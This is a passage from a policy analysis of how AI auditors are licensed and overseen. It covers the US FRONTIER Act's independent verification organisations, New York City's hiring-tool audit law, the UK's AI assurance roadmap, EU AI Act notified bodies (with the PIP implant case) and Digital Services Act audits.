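To obtain a licence, an IVO must submit a plan covering its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will follow up on faults, and how it will keep pace with new technology. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Licensing therefore tests competence, unlike California's registration. King favours this approach in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article from the think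 tank Foundation for American Innovation, because it avoids fixing technical standards in law. Some supporters of California's SB 813 give the same reason.

Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813, likes that competing IVOs would all apply one public standard. That standard is the weakest part of the July text. Under it, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. If a model will bring benefits worth $30 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 4%, the expected loss is $40 billion and it fails. Auditors have no test that can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance of something that has never happened, and they would also have to estimate the benefits. Two honest IVOs could easily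 disagree, and a developer could hire the more optimistic one.

The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that misleads the government about its plan, departs from it in an important way, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This last rule is promising because it makes an auditor's licence depend on results as well as paperwork.

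Revocation deters an auditor only if officials can catch its misconduct. In the previous section's example, with $5 million in future profits at stake, the chance of removal had to exceed 24%. The July text would make detection much more likely than in California. IVOs would send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not have the final version softened first. Officials could inspect the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, and could order a new assessment to check the findings. The profits at stake could also be larger, and at $20 million the required chance of removal falls to 6%. But if only three or four IVOs are licensed, the Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke a license and leave that IVO's clients without an auditor.

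After each assessment, a developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether the plan is good enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report it within a week. This addresses the complaint that companies change their systems after outside evaluators have left. An IVO may also refer violations to the US Attorney General, and to state attorneys general who have asked for referrals. If it believes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days and, after a fuller finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. Developers that obstruct an assessment could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

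An IVO that uses these referral powers is reporting its own client to prosecutors or regulators, and that client can hire a different IVO next time. A duty to refer is therefore more useful than a permission, because the IVO can tell the client it had no choice. The July text imposes that duty only for imminent catastrophes.

### Immunity, money and expiry

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from any model it had assessed. The July text makes one exception, for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. A claimant would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court. Even extreme carelessness would not be enough, and nobody could sue an IVO for a catastrophe that destroyed only property.

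There is a good argument for giving auditors some protection, because the threat of ruin might keep capable firms out of the market. Immunity also costs victims little compensation, since a catastrophe under the act can mean over $1 billion in damage and an auditor with assets of $20 million could pay at most 2% of that. But a lawsuit that bankrupts an auditor still punishes it and can expose what it knew. The July text replaces most of that deterrent with the possible loss of a licence. A limit on damages, with no immunity for gross negligence, would preserve more of the deterrent without exposing auditors to unlimited claims.

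Revocation will not replace lawsuits unless the licensing office has enough staff to inspect auditors' work. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, plus fees from auditors and large developers, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July text moves licensing to the new Under Secretary and drops the funding. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this its main criticism. The July text does call for a yearly report from Congress's audit office on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are, which could reveal a shortage but would not fund staff to fix it.

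The June draft put a three-year limit on its override of state laws on AI development, though not on the licences, so states could have acted again if the federal system disappointed them. The July text narrows the override to safety disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting but gives it no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the override targets. SB 315 lets developers comply through an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime also requires independent audits at least as strict as its own.

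In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the override and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected whistleblowers against retaliation. The omission matters for audits because an employee may be the only person who can reveal that a company has deceived its auditor. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on frontier AI auditing, called the July text the strongest AI safety proposal so far, citing its auditing provisions and narrower override.

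Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version keeps the Commerce Department regulator, the IVOs and the power to block dangerous models, and sets no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside it. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although talks continue.

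Two other proposals compete with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators test models against government standards. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

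Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before the Illinois duty begins and well before anyone could obtain a federal licence.

### New York City: a mandate that employers could ignore

New York City already requires some AI audits but does not license the auditors. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favours people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by that of the most favoured group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify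 applicants that they use such a tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for repeated violations.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

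These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides whether its tool meets that description and does not have to publish or explain the decision. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing uses no covered tool or has ignored the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law did not apply to them and published nothing.

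The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined the city department responsible for the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants rarely know whether software rejected them, so few could have complained. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

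Illinois has avoided the worst of these mistakes. Revenue and computing power are much clearer criteria than an employer's opinion of how much it relies on a score. The state will publish a list of registered large frontier developers, and each must publish an audit report, so a missing report will be obvious. There are perhaps five to ten such companies, few enough for journalists to check. But Illinois could still repeat New York's other mistake of giving enforcement to officials who lacked the means or inclination to judge what they received, and a worthless audit report is much harder to notice than a missing one.

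### Whether to wait for competent auditors

The Business Software Alliance's complaint that AI auditing lacks standards is stronger against SB 315 than against California's laws, because developers in Illinois cannot choose to wait for standards before being audited. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standard yet exists for auditing the safety of frontier AI. An auditor with a deadline and no standard may resort to checking what is easy, such as whether a policy exists and someone has signed it. The audit would then add cost and give a misleading impression of safety.

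New York's experience only partly supports this objection. Auditors there had a precise calculation to perform, and new firms appeared to perform it. The visible failures came from vague rules on coverage and passive enforcement. But the precision of the task also made it narrow, so an employer could comply without anyone checking whether its tool predicted job performance. A legislature can cause box-ticking by writing too specific a test, as well as by requiring audits before auditors are ready.

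MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois's 2028 start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build expertise. The number of audits will also be small. If eight developers each needed ten specialists for a full year, they would need 80 people from a workforce of perhaps a few hundred. Many of those people have other jobs, and some work for the developers, but staffing the audits is still possible. A date in law also makes training auditors a less risky investment, because few investors will pay for it if the customers may never appear.

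The July text of the FRONTIER Act would handle this more neatly by requiring upper-tier developers to hire an IVO within a year of the government licensing the first one with capacity to take on work. The duty would start only once there was at least one competent auditor. But an understaffed or unwilling office could postpone assessments indefinitely by licensing nobody. A final deadline, after which government staff would carry out the assessments, would prevent this.

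The objection is therefore a good reason to expect little from the first Illinois reports, but a weaker reason to have delayed the law. The reports must describe the auditors' methods and the information they reviewed, so outside experts will be able to identify shallow audits unless developers redact too much of those descriptions. The state could cheaply improve the audits by setting a minimum level of access for auditors and having an official compare the reports each year.

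### A private market or a government tester

Another objection is to private firms doing the checks, not to the checks being compulsory. Only about five developers are at the frontier, so even an auditor paid equally by all of them would get 20% of its audit income from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below the 15% limit in some independence rules. An auditor could reduce its dependence by taking on other business, as large accountancy firms do, but only if that business came from other clients.

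A government tester does not need to win next year's contract, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons when testing whether a model could help someone build one. Cost need not be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough, continuous audit would cost "several million" dollars a year. If the figure is $5 million, covering five developers would cost $25 million, a quarter of what the June draft would have authorised for CAISI. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also looked to federal testing in a framework described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

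The current drafts make the claim that the government would be quicker less convincing. The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write licensing rules and then up to a year after the first suitable licence, so its assessments could begin after about 18 months if nothing went wrong. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act draft would also take 18 months to start. CAISI could move faster by expanding its existing testing, but it would depend on companies' cooperation until Congress gave it a right of access.

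Government testers also have conflicts of interest. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, and other departments buy AI from the companies it would be testing. An administration could press officials to pass a favoured company's model or delay a critic's. Licensing does not fully solve this problem, because under the July text the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official who grants and revokes every licence. But several IVOs would at least produce several opinions. An official who wanted to suppress a finding would have to overrule a signed report that had also gone to the developer and to any state attorney general who had requested it.

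The two kinds of work also need different people. Testing whether a model can design a pathogen takes scientists who are in short supply, secure facilities and sometimes secret information, all of which the government is well placed to provide. Checking whether managers followed their own release rules takes time inside the company and resembles ordinary auditing, which private firms know how to do. For the few largest developers, it seems better for the government to test for dangerous capabilities and for licensed auditors to examine the company's controls. The case for a competitive private market is stronger among the smaller developers in the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, where there could eventually be enough clients for an auditor to survive losing one, but the July text requires no licence for that tier.

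## The United Kingdom: certifying the profession and funding the market

The British government is trying to build an AI auditing profession good enough that companies will choose to pay for it. It neither licenses AI auditors nor requires anyone to hire one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the plan in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. "Assurance" is the British term for measuring and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. It includes third-party audits, consultancy, training, software tools and a company's checks on its own systems.

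### Why DSIT began with people

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. Its plan excluded certifying AI products.

Under process certification, an audit firm might obtain a certificate for its method of testing a hiring tool for bias. Customers would then know better what they were buying, and British firms could use the certificate abroad if it followed an international standard. But auditors often combine several methods to suit a client, so one certificate might cover only a small part of the job. Best practice is also still changing, and DSIT feared that certificates would imply a consensus that does not exist and make methods harder to update. DSIT also worried about cost, since certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of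 IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and the expense has led many firms to opt out.

If assurance firms were accredited, UKAS, the national accreditation body, would do it. DSIT thought the firms differed too much for a single set of requirements, and that there were too few standards to accredit them against. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but such certification is only one kind of assurance.

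DSIT chose to begin with individuals, largely because the other two routes seemed premature. It did not think the field was ready for a regulated profession either, so a group of experts would first write a code of ethics and describe the skills practitioners need. Certification or registration would come later, probably starting with auditors. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a common standard of competence for security professionals and recognises specialisms within it.

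This order makes sense, because people can agree that an auditor should be honest and understand machine learning before they agree on how to test a frontier model. But certifying individuals does not affect who pays for an audit or how much the auditor can see. Unlike ISO/IEC 42006, it also does not restrict conflicts of interest at the audit firm.

### The size of the market

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in. The estimates come from a market analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics.

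| Type of supplier | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms that also sell assurance | 182 |
| Specialist assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that check the AI they use themselves | 33 |

The £1.01 billion therefore covers more than independent auditing. AI developers are the largest group of suppliers, and specialists account for only £0.36 billion. The count leaves out charities and universities because they do not sell commercial services. An earlier government study found only 17 specialists in 2023, though a more thorough search may explain some of the increase. The number of firms also seems to depend heavily on definitions, since DSIT gives 524 in the roadmap's foreword and 161 in its introduction.

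Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion in GVA by 2035 if the growth of the past five years continues, even with many of today's obstacles in place. This is growth of about 18% a year from 2024. The roadmap's higher figure, £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption disappear, requires about 30% a year for 11 years. Few industries sustain that rate, so the figure is better read as an aspiration than a forecast.

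### Four barriers on the supply side

DSIT names four barriers to a better market:

- **Quality.** Customers cannot tell good assurance from bad, and technical standards are incomplete. A World Privacy Forum report found that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics.
- **Skills.** Firms, especially small ones, struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law, governance and standards.
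- **Access to information.** Clients may withhold training data or internal documents as commercially confidential. Others do not know what an auditor needs, and may put their own security at risk by sharing too much.
- **Innovation.** Testing methods have to keep up with AI, but firms have little commercial reason to invest in them and few places to collaborate with developers.

All four concern the supply of assurance. A year earlier, DSIT had treated weak demand as an equally important problem. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% were comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. While 98% had heard of risk assessments, only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations. Frontier Economics had suggested incentives for companies to take up assurance,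 but the roadmap includes none.

The 2024 plan contained a small measure to increase demand. DSIT was developing AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment for companies, and hoped eventually to build it into government purchasing. Doing so might improve how suppliers manage AI, but they could complete the self-assessment without hiring an auditor.

### The consortium and the fund

The government launched its expert group, the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*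 explains that in that time the group is to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registration, and a statement of the information that auditors need. It will also recommend data standards and a route to a recognised profession.

The work on information could help clients who are willing to share it but unprepared, though it will do less about clients with something to hide. Without the legal right of access that Illinois gives its auditors, a British auditor can only cite best practice and, if the client still refuses, decline the job or report the gap.

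The other main measure is an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. According to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), it can support work including research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, with a focus on highly capable AI. There is a good economic argument for such a subsidy, because private firms will invest too little in better tests. A firm that invents one bears the whole cost, but rivals can copy it and the public gains from safer systems. A better test also improves every audit that uses it. However, the fund does not pay clients' audit fees, so it would not immediately change the decision of a company that finds an audit slightly too expensive.

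Much of the money may already have gone to one institution. In January 2026 NPL announced that it would run a new Centre for AI Measurement, which it called a cornerstone of the fund. The government is giving the centre £10.5 million (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). If that comes out of the £11 million, about £0.5 million remains for everyone else. DSIT spent roughly that much on an earlier competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, in which four teams developed ways to audit AI for bias. DSIT has published their solutions but gives no figures on how many auditors use them.

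### What has arrived and what is late

| Commitment | Original timing | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | End of 2024 | Published September 2025 |
| Consortium | No date | Running since June 2026 |
| Code of ethics, skills framework, information requirements | Consortium's first year | In preparation |
| First round of the innovation fund | Spring 2026 | Apparently not open by late September |
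| Professional certification | After the skills framework and code | No date |

techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference on 28 September, lists a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The Centre for AI Measurement was also still choosing its priorities, and invited evidence until 9 October on which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

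Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the department behind the plan, in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). Narayan, who had announced the consortium a month earlier, now attends cabinet, so the plan has kept its political sponsor. At the end of November, Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, described delivery of the roadmap as well underway. Buckley works for techUK, the technology trade association, which is helping to deliver it. The new institutions exist, but customers looking for a competent auditor still have no government-backed register or certificate to consult.

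Private certifiers are already offering product certification, which the roadmap left aside. In October, BSI launched assurance schemes covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks, according to Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Customers may therefore come to rely on product certificates before they have a reliable way to judge the people doing the testing.

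### What existing credentials cover

Individuals can already obtain credentials in related subjects. The IAPP offers a certificate in AI governance, BCS has one in building AI ethically, and the Alliance for Data Science Professionals certifies data scientists. There are also courses for internal auditors and cybersecurity specialists. DSIT found the quality of the existing certifications hard to establish, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

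The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with DSIT to study what an AI auditor needs to know. It concluded that every auditor must understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector in question, and be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. People who test models need deeper technical knowledge, and those who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy. Existing credentials cover some of this knowledge and skill, but none offers a clear route into the job. Employers mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

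Passing an examination on AI governance is also poor evidence that someone can find faults a developer has missed or concealed. A better test would give candidates a system and a set of company records with faults planted in both, then count how many they found. This test would be expensive to keep up to date, but the government could reasonably fund it because every employer and client could use the results.

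### Whether anyone will want the credential

The main advantage of the British approach is that people can learn to do assurance work before the law defines it. A professional body can revise a skills framework much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute such as New York's narrow hiring law. Newcomers can also keep working without a certificate. About 60% of British assurance suppliers are small or medium-sized, and some could not easily afford a long accreditation process. A two-person firm could instead cite its founders' qualifications.

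The same freedom may leave the credential with few buyers, and it also weakens discipline. If certification let an auditor earn £10,000 a year more for 20 years (an invented figure), expulsion would cost the auditor at most £200,000, and they could go on auditing without the certificate. A doctor who is struck off, by contrast, loses the right to practise. An audit firm could gain far more from leniency (up to $1.2 million in the first section's example) than its employee would lose by going along with it. A code of ethics would still help an employee who wanted to refuse, especially if other employers respected it.

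Supporters reply that demand is already growing. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (techUK, 2026) reports that investors want assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. The article gives no figures, and techUK's members include companies that sell assurance. Foreign law is a more dependable source of demand. DSIT cites research showing that British users increasingly look to the EU's AI Act and New York's audit law when they seek assurance, and the Illinois audits will begin in 2028. But those jurisdictions do not have to recognise a British qualification, so the consortium's work on international compatibility matters.

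The government could also buy assurance itself. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, help set requirements for assurance in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS approve the firms that meet them. Public buyers would then have a list of approved suppliers, which private clients could also use. Buckley likewise regards purchasing as a useful checkpoint, because most infrastructure operators buy AI rather than build it. The Engineering Council reports that BCS wants to go further and make professional registration essential for all public-sector technology jobs.

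A purchasing rule would answer the objection about demand better than more publicity for assurance would. The government could announce now that from, say, 2029, suppliers of high-risk AI to public bodies will need an audit led by a certified auditor. That would give people a reason to train and set a deadline for the consortium. It would also weaken the case for the British approach, because uncertified newcomers would lose access to those contracts.

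### Promoting an industry while judging it

The government wants the assurance industry to grow, which could make it reluctant to expose bad work. Gross value added (GVA) is a poor measure of success because a worthless audit sold for £300,000 adds about as much to it as a careful one at the same price. Strict rules that drove out incompetent firms could even lower it.

Several members of the consortium also have commercial interests. BCS is leading work on a register that it might later run, and it noted in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that the plan reflected its members' long-standing recommendations. BSI sells certification. The techUK-led industry advisory group represents companies that build and buy AI.

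Professions have usually developed this way because practitioners know the work best. The consortium also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts, who have no obvious commercial stake. Because the code is voluntary, a weak one would do less harm than a weak licensing rule. The risk will grow if the government makes the credential a condition of public contracts. Before doing so, it could have UKAS accredit whoever issues the certificate, give disciplinary decisions to people who neither sell nor buy assurance, and publish the results of repeat audits on a random sample of certified auditors' work.

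## The European Union: certifiers authorised by the state

In the European Union, makers of products such as lifts and pacemakers must often pay a private certifier to examine the product before they can sell it. A member state must first authorise the certifier. EU law calls an authorised certifier a notified body, because the member state notifies the European Commission of its decision. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this system to AI. The best evidence of how well the system works comes from medical devices.

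### How a certifier gains and loses its status

A certifier that wants to assess facial-recognition systems would normally begin with its national accreditation body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four people at Germany's accreditation body, describes accreditation as the preferred way to demonstrate technical competence. Europe's accreditors have chosen ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for the AI Act's own procedure because the work covers a system's technical documentation as well as its maker's management. A certifier without accreditation can submit other evidence, under the version of Article 29 that SpringLex reproduces.

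The certifier then applies to its country's notifying authority. Under the amended act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the certifier must be independent of the system's provider (usually the developer) and of the provider's competitors. It may not design, sell or advise on the systems it assesses. It also needs liability insurance and enough in-house expertise to judge any work it subcontracts. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited, and two months if it relied on other evidence. If nobody objects, the certifier can start work and its certificates count throughout the EU. Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to give each notified body a number and publish an up-to-date list.

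The notifying authority continues to monitor the certifier and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status. If a member state fails to deal with an incompetent notified body, the Commission can do so itself. After a withdrawal, the certifier's clients keep their certificates for nine months, but only if national officials confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Clients therefore have some reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation.

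### How a product earns its CE mark

The CE mark is the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law. An AI system that needs an outside check earns it under the act's own procedure as follows:

1. The provider builds the system to meet the act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and documents how it has done so.
2. It sets up a quality management system, which covers design, testing and monitoring after sale.
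3. It applies to a notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another.
4. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the documentation. It can inspect training and test data and run its own tests. If these leave the question open, it can demand access to the model itself, including its parameters.
5. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate for up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products. It then returns for periodic audits. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.
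6. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, followed by the notified body's number.

Notified bodies must also tell each other which certificates they have refused or withdrawn. A company that fails an assessment will find it harder to switch unnoticed to a more lenient certifier, although it can still choose the one reputed to be most lenient when it first applies.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

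| AI system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to check the system itself |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Safety components of products that need an outside check, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body for that product; some product laws let makers that follow harmonised standards check their own |
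| AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery | Nobody under the AI Act; other laws are to add AI requirements |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | No CE mark; the Commission can test them itself |

For biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, a public authority replaces the private certifier.

A company can therefore put a hiring tool on the European market after checking it itself, while New York City requires an independent audit of similar tools. Jacobs and colleagues find a less obvious gap in the rules for medical devices. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside check, and most custom-made medical devices are exempt from that check. Custom-made software that informs life-or-death diagnoses can therefore be exempt from both review by a notified body and the act's other requirements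 for high-risk systems.

They also found that, under the procedures for some products, certifiers would examine the AI system but not its maker's quality management system. This matters because a single inspection reveals little about an AI system that keeps learning after it is sold. They warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would instead let some certifiers examine only the quality management system. The final amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Union, 2026), requires both examinations.

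### The reward for following standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a system which follows one meets the legal requirements the standard covers. With this presumption of conformity, a company doesn't have to devise its own proof of compliance. If the company makes a biometric system, following the standards can also mean it doesn't have to hire a notified body.

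The first section's example shows roughly how much that is worth. The company turned down an outside check because it expected to lose $0.1 million. If it could check itself and be sure of the $2 million in business, it would spend up to $2 million on meeting the standards. This is a strong incentive to improve if the standards are demanding. But a company that wrongly claims to have followed them gets the same reward, and officials may discover the error only after the system is on sale.

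Europe's standards organisations also missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Until standards cover the other requirements, providers of biometric systems cannot use the exemption. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give them the presumption of conformity either.

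### The timetable and the number of certifiers

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were delayed. Some countries had also been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies began to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for biometrics, hiring and other listed uses (originally August 2026) |
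| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product certifiers to apply for AI status |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Very few certifiers are ready, and there may still be no notified bodies designated under the AI Act. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March 2026 that the Dutch accreditation council had made it the first accredited certifier of biometric AI under the act. BSI obtained temporary accreditation from the same council on 24 March. Neither announced the further step of being notified by a member state. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that designate certifiers for AI-enabled medical devices.

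As a stopgap, the amendment lets notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, provided that officials have already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. According to its preamble, this power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the requirements for those products begin. The operative article sets only a deadline for applying, so notified bodies may be able to continue beyond the 18 months while they wait for a decision. The Commission should settle early whether they can, because a shortage of notified bodies has already caused problems for medical devices.

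### What a certifier missed at PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that several hundred thousand women received. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, until French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, in 2013.

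TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It did not inspect the company's business records or have the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 and argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court agreed that certification was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer,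 it held that a negligent certifier could in principle be liable for harm to patients. An appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

TÜV Rheinland's work resembled the lower levels of the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, at which an auditor can catch mistakes but assumes the client is honest. In response, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices required a surprise visit at least once every five years, with tests on samples. The AI Act's procedure requires periodic audits but no surprise visits. A dishonest provider of facial recognition could show the certifier one model and sell another, much as PIP did with its silicone.

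### The shortage that followed

The 2017 regulation also made every notified body for medical devices apply again under stricter rules. There were about 80 of these bodies in 2013, but only about 20 had qualified under the new rules when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to figures the Commission published when it proposed a delay. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reported in 2022 that certification was taking 13 to 18 months on average, roughly twice as long as before.

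In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older medical devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. The number of notified bodies recovered to about 50 by 2025. Stricter authorisation contributed to the backlog by reducing the supply of certifiers just as the EU required existing devices to be certified again. Notified bodies also complained that manufacturers applied late and sent incomplete files.

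The AI Act avoids part of this mistake. A company can keep selling any type and model of AI system already on the market when the new rules begin, without a new certificate, until it significantly changes the design. This will shorten the queue, but it also rewards companies for rushing systems out before the deadline. Demand should also be lower because most listed uses don't need a notified body. AI-enabled medical devices will be the hardest case, since they depend on certifiers that have only recently recovered from the last shortage.

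### Auditors that no state has authorised

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year, as Google (2025) explains in its response to its own audit. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and restricts the other work auditors may do for the same client. But auditors do not need a licence, and each platform chooses its own auditor.

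Three of the Big Four accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* They and their competitors did find failings. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
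| Individual obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |
| Individual obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |

Most platforms failed overall because one failed obligation is usually enough. They did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. Of the 2025 reports, 43% gave a negative opinion on this duty.

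The auditors were much less useful on the DSA's broadest duty, which is to assess and reduce risks to society, such as harm to public health or elections. Albert found that they mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process and rarely asked whether it had judged the risks well. In the first round, auditors also declined to give an opinion on this duty for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this, saying that the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

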